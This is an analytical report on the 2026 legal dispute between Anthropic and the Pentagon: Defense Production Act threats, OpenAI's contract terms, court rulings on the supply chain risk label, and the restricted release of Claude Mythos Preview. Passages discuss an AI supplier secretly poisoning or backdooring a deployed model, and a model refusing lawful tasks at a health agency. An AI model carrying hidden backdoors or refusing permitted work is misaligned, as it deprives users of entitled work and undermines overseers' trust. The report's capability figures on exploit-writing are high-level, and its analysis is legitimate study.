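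Title I lets the president move the government's orders to the front of the queue. This is routine, but it would not have helped here because the Pentagon already had Claude. He can also make a company accept a contract, and he can allocate its goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

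Whether this would have worked depends on what Hegseth wanted. If he only wanted Anthropic to drop its contractual limits, the government could argue that he was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it does not sell Claude to anyone without those limits, so the order was for a new product. By default, the regulations let a company reject orders for products it does not supply. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, though the act's broad wording arguably favoured the government.

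An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and forcing a company to remove values from its model might violate its freedom of speech. Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

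Defying a valid order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to obey under protest and go to court within days. He also thought Hegseth might not need a court to agree with him if the threat was credible enough to make the company give in. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senator Warren, in a statement with fellow Democrat Andy Kim, said Congress had not passed the act to let Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies".

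Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Claude was essential and the other that its maker was a danger. But they do not necessarily conflict. An army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more worrying. Hegseth could have seen the two measures as alternative solutions to that problem, either taking control of the supply or finding another one.

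The contradiction is real if the alleged danger is sabotage. If Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models, forcing it to keep supplying them, or to train a new one, would give it more opportunities to do so. The threat to compel Anthropic makes sense if Hegseth was worried about the contract terms, but very little sense if he thought the company might sabotage its models.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

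OpenAI reached an agreement for classified systems on 27 February, the day of the two posts. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's limits. The contract language OpenAI published alongside the list is weaker than the list itself.

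| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance |
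| Supplier's control after deployment | None | OpenAI runs and updates its own safeguards, and its cleared staff are involved |

The surveillance terms improved a lot on 2 March. The new language covers the deliberate tracking of Americans with personal data bought from commercial sources, which was Amodei's example of what current law allows. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave some room for argument, since software that searches large datasets can collect information on Americans that nobody asked for.

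The weapons clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control. If the department relaxed its policy and no law required human control, the clause as written would cover less. OpenAI says this cannot happen because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text gives a date for only one policy, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which it cites for testing requirements. It gives no date for the policies on human control.

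Howard and Versweyveld (2026) took up the problem within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*. It became a practical problem in June, when Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

OpenAI relies more on technology than on wording. It supplies the model only through the cloud, so nobody can load it onto a drone, and it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. OpenAI argues that this protects its red lines better than a usage policy does. It has a good point about enforcement, because Anthropic could not have detected a violation.

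This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the government's case against Anthropic. In his memo, Michael warned of a supplier that could change a model's behaviour during an operation. OpenAI can update its filters while the department is using the model, but Anthropic had no such access to Claude. The department let OpenAI have more technical control than Anthropic ever had, apparently because OpenAI agreed that the law would set the limits on military use.

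Endrias and Rozenshtein see two possibilities. If OpenAI's restrictions are as strong as Anthropic's, the government punished one company for what it tolerated from another. If they amount to little more than existing law, the government can say it treated the companies differently because their terms differed. The published language on weapons fits the second reading better. On surveillance, the gap between the companies' terms after the March amendment is small enough that it is hard to see why the department could not have offered Anthropic similar terms. OpenAI said it had asked for the same terms to be available to all developers and that it opposed the designation.

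### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget, but nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

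The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or set conditions on critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. The boundaries of "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" are unclear, and the military could find out in the middle of an operation that the supplier draws them differently. If eight suppliers each had their own list of limits, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which lawful task. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation was unlawful, accept that such a supplier can be a "single point of failure".

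Anthropic argues that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, and said that it had not accepted. Anthropic's judgment deserves weight because it knows a lot about how its model fails. But the department also tests the models, and could reach the same conclusion without a limit in the contract.

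The surveillance argument is more political. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model could combine them into a picture of almost anyone's life, and do so for millions of people at once. Restricting the military to lawful use is a weak safeguard if the law relies on nobody having the staff to combine these records. Amodei is probably right about this gap in the law, but Congress can close it, so a company's claim to set the limit looks weakest here.

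The two sides were partly answering different questions, since the government can decide what the military does and a company can decide what it is willing to sell. Amodei accepted the department's right to go elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers. A refusal to sell works as a veto only if the buyer has no good substitute, and in February the department had relied on Claude alone on classified networks. That reliance was a reason to find a second supplier quickly, but it does not explain a ban at a civilian agency such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

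Rozenshtein thinks that Congress should write the rules for military AI, and that Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the Pentagon if Congress had done so. In his June memorandum, Trump instead ordered the review of Directive 3000.09. Crowell & Moring report that he also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies on AI in national security.

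## The court rulings on the supply chain risk label

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts on 9 March 2026 because Hegseth had imposed it under two laws. In August a district judge in San Francisco ruled for the company on almost every claim. In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon. The label is therefore unlawful under one law and, for now, valid under the other.

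The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and covers only the Defense Department's sensitive national security systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explained that a company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit after an agency notifies it of an exclusion under the 2018 act. Congress barred every other court from reviewing such an exclusion, so Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit. It challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors in the district court in California.

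### What each law allows

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit each described the statute at issue in its case.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
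| Technology covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Covered information technology products and the data on them |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and milder measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the kinds of action the agency may take |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials; explain to congressional committees which milder measures the secretary considered | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
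| Reach | Contracts and subcontracts for the covered systems | The agency's contracts, and subcontracts for its work |
| Court | District court | D.C. Circuit only |

One law covers an adversary who might "subvert" a system, while section 4713 covers any person who might "manipulate" one. This difference matters because it is a stretch to call a supplier an adversary for insisting on a contract term, but easier to argue that a company manipulates a model's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. But the broad verb in each law comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious additions, and lawyers often interpret such endings in light of the earlier items. Read that way, section 4713 also requires something hostile.

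Neither law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors, as the government conceded in California.

### The case in California

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It blocked Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. In her decision, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. She did not require it to use Claude, and it could still switch to other models by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later asked that court to wait for the ruling in Washington.

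On 27 August Lin granted summary judgment, which allows a judge to rule without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. In a 59-page ruling, she held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Hegseth's designation fell outside section 3252 and was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it lacked a proper reasoned basis. She found that nine agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had broken a separate law by ordering, without legal authority, an end to the use of Anthropic's products.

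Lin ruled against Anthropic on a few points. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had cited the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She also found that five agencies, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, had not broken the separate law because they had taken only interim steps. She still held those five responsible for violating Anthropic's constitutional rights.

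### The case in Washington

On 8 April, a D.C. Circuit panel of Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while they reviewed it. The panel wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk. But it concluded that the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war outweighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company. The panel agreed to hear the case quickly.

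The Pentagon could keep removing Claude through the spring and summer despite Lin's injunction because she had blocked the designation under one law, while the exclusion under the other stayed in force.

On 4 June, about two weeks after the oral argument, Anthropic told the court that it had received the department's decision on whether to reconsider the exclusion. The company filed a second petition, and the judges joined the two cases later that month.

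Outside groups overwhelmingly supported Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit listed fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs supporting the company, from groups including civil liberties organizations, Catholic theologians, former judges and former heads of the armed services. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in their personal capacities, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. The only brief for the department came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed with three other associations, presents the industry's side. In a brief to Lin, trade associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment.

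On 25 September Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, ruled for the department. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk the 2018 act covers, and he also rejected the constitutional claims. Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

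### Control of a deployed model

Michael's memo of 2 March was the only risk analysis behind the section 3252 designation. He wrote it one working day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

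Neither claim fits the undisputed evidence that a deployed model does not change and that Anthropic cannot access it. The company's head of public sector also told the Northern District of California that the department and the cloud companies test each new model by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

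The government's position changed as this evidence came in. On 17 March, Michael told Lin it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

Their remaining worry was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would supply a new version with a hidden change. Testers might miss a change that appeared only in rare situations, because they have to judge the model from samples of its behaviour. Nobody, including the developer, can read a model's weights and work out everything it will do. This is the more common meaning of "black box", and the one that applies here. Michael's memo used the term for a system that a hostile company controls from outside.

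That is a real problem, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black box model. Lin added that the department decides when to install a new version and had not shown that its tests were inadequate. The department had also audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended changes and did not claim to have found any.

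Katsas and Rao were more worried about unpredictability. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the May hearing, as Bloomberg Government reported. Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". In the September opinion, he relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude. For example, the company has blocked Claude from helping with biological and nuclear weapons, and it trains Claude on a written constitution whose values include individual privacy and political freedom. A model with those values might refuse a lawful surveillance task regardless of the contract's terms.

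This argument doesn't depend on secret access or a plot, but it sounds more like a complaint about a product than a fear of sabotage. Lin found no sign that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributed the refusals it encountered to malice or even carelessness. A customer whose software refuses too many requests can ask for a better version or buy from someone else.

### Distrust as a reason

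Since other companies' models are opaque too, the department needed a reason to exclude only Anthropic's. The department's lawyers said it could no longer trust Anthropic, largely for the reasons in Michael's memo but also because of the refusals at the disease agency.

Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had interfered with military operations or planned to. The Northern District of California record showed no supply chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March. The only earlier document offered in support was a contractor's preliminary due diligence report, which was dated two days after Hegseth first threatened the designation and gave no evidence of the alleged risks.

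Officials' conduct after the designation also counted against them. Michael was still negotiating with Amodei the day after Hegseth signed it. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. The government gave Lin no explanation for working so closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

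Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and his own department required. He declared that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and lacked the required discussion of alternatives. Department regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI supply chain assessments, but the department had not changed the regulation.

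These failures matter because an official who has to compare the options may find a less drastic one. The department could have used its ordinary procurement powers to stop buying Claude. The government replied that those powers would not adequately address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, since its model might reach the military inside another company's product. That concern is reasonable, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontractors.

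She concluded that asking probing questions or being stubborn about terms does not make a supplier a potential adversary. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks, and reasoned that its limits would mean nothing if the secretary could use it against anyone he found too difficult to trust.

Katsas applied an easier test for the department to meet than Lin, who had looked for some reason to expect sabotage. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In his view, the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

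The two judges drew different conclusions from that dispute. Lin stressed that Anthropic had neither acted on the executive's question nor objected to the operation. Her reading fits the known facts better. But a reassurance about one operation does not establish what the company will think of the next, and judges usually defer to the government's predictions about security. Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, but thought she had given too little weight to the military's uncertainty.

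The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement, since section 4713 does not require an adversary. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the Washington majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its reading, and argued that Congress's own words point to a different set of threats. The dictionary approach is awkward because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If building in refusals is a way to "manipulate" a product, the main difference between Anthropic and its rivals is how far the department trusts each of them.

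### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for what it says, even if the company is a government supplier. Under the test Lin used, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without that motive.

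Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations. Hegseth also announced the punishment on social media before the formal process began. The Northern District of California saw this as an effort to make a public example of a critic.

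The government reasonably replied that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without being designated, and that trouble came only when it refused the "all lawful uses" clause. On 24 February, Hegseth had explicitly linked the threat to that clause. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted this account. Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

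Lin answered that the limits had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and granted Anthropic a security clearance. She also relied on a later court filing, in which government lawyers said they feared secret changes to the model regardless of what rights the contract gave the department. She read this as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the clause.

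That last argument is weak. Lawyers' reasoning months later is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February, and Lin herself thought the record plausibly showed that the department would have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public. Her evidence from the posts and the memo is much stronger. The contract dispute and the public criticism probably both influenced Hegseth, so the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what.

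The judges were also reviewing different actions. Courts use a more lenient test, known as *Pickering* balancing, when the government acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that the test did not apply, because banning a company across the whole government and telling private firms to shun it goes far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too. The Washington judges were reviewing only one department's decision about its own supply chain, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing choice.

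The rulings still conflict despite the difference in scope. Lin also found that the section 3252 designation itself was retaliatory. That designation had a similar effect to the exclusion that Katsas upheld, and the same official issued both on the same day.

The free speech group FIRE (2026) and its allies argued more broadly in their brief to Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's choices in designing Claude, including the safeguards, as well as its public statements about them. If courts agreed, the government would find it harder to penalise a developer for the values it trains into a model. Lin did not need to decide this. She ruled on retaliation and left open Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination.

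### Notice before the penalty

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to warn people and hear their side before it takes away something they have a right to. Nobody has a right to a government contract, but under what lawyers call the "stigma-plus" test, a company can have a protected interest if the government damages its reputation and also removes a legal benefit, such as the right to be considered for contracts.

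Lin found both kinds of harm, and she found no urgency that prevented the department from hearing from Anthropic first. She relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no principled difference between that label and the supply chain risk label.

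A hearing before the government applied the label would probably have been useful. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, a mistake the company could have corrected in a letter. Secrecy didn't rule out a hearing, since the government later filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

The D.C. Circuit majority found the process fair because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let the company contest them. The 2018 act allows delayed notice when an urgent security interest requires immediate action, but the supplier must get a chance to respond as soon as practicable after the urgent need has passed. Anthropic said it did not receive the decision on reconsideration until June, three months after the exclusion took effect.

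The claim of urgency is the least convincing part of the government's case. Anthropic pointed out to the court that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. If the country being at war was a reason to act fast against a dangerous supplier, it was also a reason to remove the supplier's product fast, which the department did not do. A warning would not have let Anthropic tamper with the deployed models either, because it had no access to them.

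The *Hesai* decision may now help Anthropic in Washington as well. On 19 August, the day after that ruling, Anthropic sent the judges a letter about a new legal authority, presumably *Hesai*. If the full court thinks the two decisions conflict, it has a reason to take the case.

### What remains in force

| Who | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Defense Department | May keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under section 4713, but not under section 3252 |
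| Defence contractors | May not use Claude for department work; may use it for other customers and their own business |
| Civil agencies | May not carry out Trump's blanket order; may drop Claude for lawful reasons of their own |

Lin decided that the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban should be set aside and that Anthropic should have a permanent injunction. She left the terms to a separate order. She said the injunction was necessary because setting aside Hegseth's actions would not stop agencies from returning to Trump's order. She refused the government's request to suspend the injunction for a week because the government had been under the temporary injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

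The government's Ninth Circuit appeal concerned only the temporary order, which Lin's August ruling has probably made irrelevant. To restore the section 3252 designation, the government would have to overturn the August ruling. Restoring the designation would matter less to the military than to Anthropic, because the Pentagon can already exclude the company under the other law. If Lin's ruling stands, Anthropic would benefit most in its dealings with civilian agencies and with businesses that sell to both the government and private customers.

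CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the majority in the Washington ruling for broadening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, so its criticism was predictable. Still, software companies that sell to the Pentagon now have reason to wonder whether their own contractual limits, or features that refuse certain uses, could get them excluded.

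On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. The prediction was based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Even if it is right, a rehearing would not by itself allow the Pentagon to use Claude again, because the exclusion has never depended on the September judgment. The exclusion would continue unless the full court suspended it or struck it down.

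## Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to a model with strong hacking ability

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products less than six weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic says these abilities come from the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so other developers' models would probably gain them too.

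Until then, the administration's quarrel with Anthropic had mostly been about contract terms. Officials now had to consider what such a model could do to banks and power grids, and whether the agencies that protect them could manage without it. By May, the White House was treating the company as both a risk and a necessity, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

### Who got access

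Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the Linux Foundation; and the bank JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

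Members were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code. When Microsoft or the Linux maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a few dozen members could protect a very large number of people. A bank that runs on old software it wrote itself benefits much less from these fixes.

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The company said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. By June maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (2026).

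The White House objected when Anthropic tried to enlarge the group. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, put the planned total at 120 companies. This would have meant adding about 70 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried that the model could be misused and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own use.

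Their first worry had some basis, because a small group in a private online forum had accessed Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement. About their second worry, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing new members with the government.

On 2 June Anthropic announced an expansion about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company was admitting about 150 new organisations, based in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. Anthropic did not explain what had happened to the White House's objection.

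The new members included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model.

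In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

### How good the model is at hacking

An attacker needs to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner did not intend. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at both tasks.

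Anthropic says the model found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in a few weeks. Some were in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. Maintainers had fixed the flaws in these three examples by the time Anthropic described them, which makes the examples more convincing than the larger total.

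Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

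These networks were easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it was inside the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control systems, though it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts.

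A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In February the institute had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

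The American testing body, CAISI, has contributed much less to the public evidence. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said CAISI had "reportedly" been testing the model in April, but CAISI does not appear to have published its results. The benchmarks that the research group Epoch AI collected for its June review include no results from CAISI.

That review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of it. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and several benchmarks were too easy to separate them.

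The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of high- and critical-severity flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million of usage at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. AISLE, a security start-up, says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. Recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so this is only partial evidence that such models could have found the flaws themselves.

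The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the library and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's improvement in finding flaws may be mostly fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws are serious. Even that would save defenders a lot of work, since people have to check every report. For an attacker, the model's better exploits matter more. Officials who took the model seriously were right to do so. The best-supported reason is its skill at exploiting flaws, as the number of flaws it found is much harder to interpret.

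### The agencies ask for access

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use the model, according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Bessent had taken Claude out of the Treasury in March, but he and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, were soon encouraging the heads of large banks to try Mythos, according to reports cited in *Anthropic’s relationship with the Trump administration seems to be thawing*. Officials in the United States, Canada and Britain met bankers to discuss the threat Mythos posed, Erickson and Koscielniak reported for Reuters. Banks are especially vulnerable because they depend on many old systems.

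On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, at the White House. Both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the rest of the government's dealings with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Both sides called the meeting productive. A person familiar with Bessent's thinking said Bessent understood that Anthropic was a private company, "but there is a role for government to play here". Four days later Trump said Anthropic was "shaping up" and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible, The Next Web reported in *Trump says Anthropic Pentagon deal is ‘possible’*.

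Accounts differ on how far the government had got with rules for using the model. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told officials and companies in an email that his office was working on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". News reports described this as setting up protocols for agencies to use Mythos. But a spokesperson for the Office of Management and Budget, where Barbaccia works, said it was "not giving access to anything to agencies" and had no policy process under way, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). In AP's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026), a White House official said that any new technology would need a period of technical evaluation before federal use.

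Access was uneven in the meantime. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies such as banks and power plants defend themselves, still did not have the model two weeks after the announcement, two sources told Axios. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what Mythos could do. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff under Trump, but it is unclear whether that was why it lacked access.

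### Using the model while defending the label

The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, had access to Mythos Preview, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One of them said others in the department were using the model too. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. At the time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic was too risky to have in its supply chain.

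Emil Michael answered on 1 May that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but that Mythos was a "separate national security moment", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. He later said that the whole government had to find out what such models could do and use them to fix its own flaws, and that it would do the same with OpenAI's models. "They’re not going to be a vendor to the Department of War," he said of Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO Says Anthropic Won’t Be DOD Vendor*.

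The government was still defending the label in court on 19 May, when its lawyer Sharon Swingle warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Outside court, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the fight over the label a "narrow contracting dispute" that would not stop the company from briefing the government.

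Michael's distinction makes sense for testing. The department may want to examine a model made by a company it distrusts, especially if enemies may soon have something similar. The distinction works less well for fixing the department's own networks. To find flaws there, the model needs access to sensitive code or systems, and the supply chain laws exist to keep untrusted products away from them. Nobody has said publicly what the NSA was doing with Mythos, but Axios noted that most other users were scanning their own systems.

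Officials were also divided. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) quotes one as saying that "Every agency except War" wanted to use Anthropic, because a department worried about Chinese attacks on the electric grid has no interest in a dispute over autonomous weapons. Another accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to find friends in the government, but admitted that it was working.

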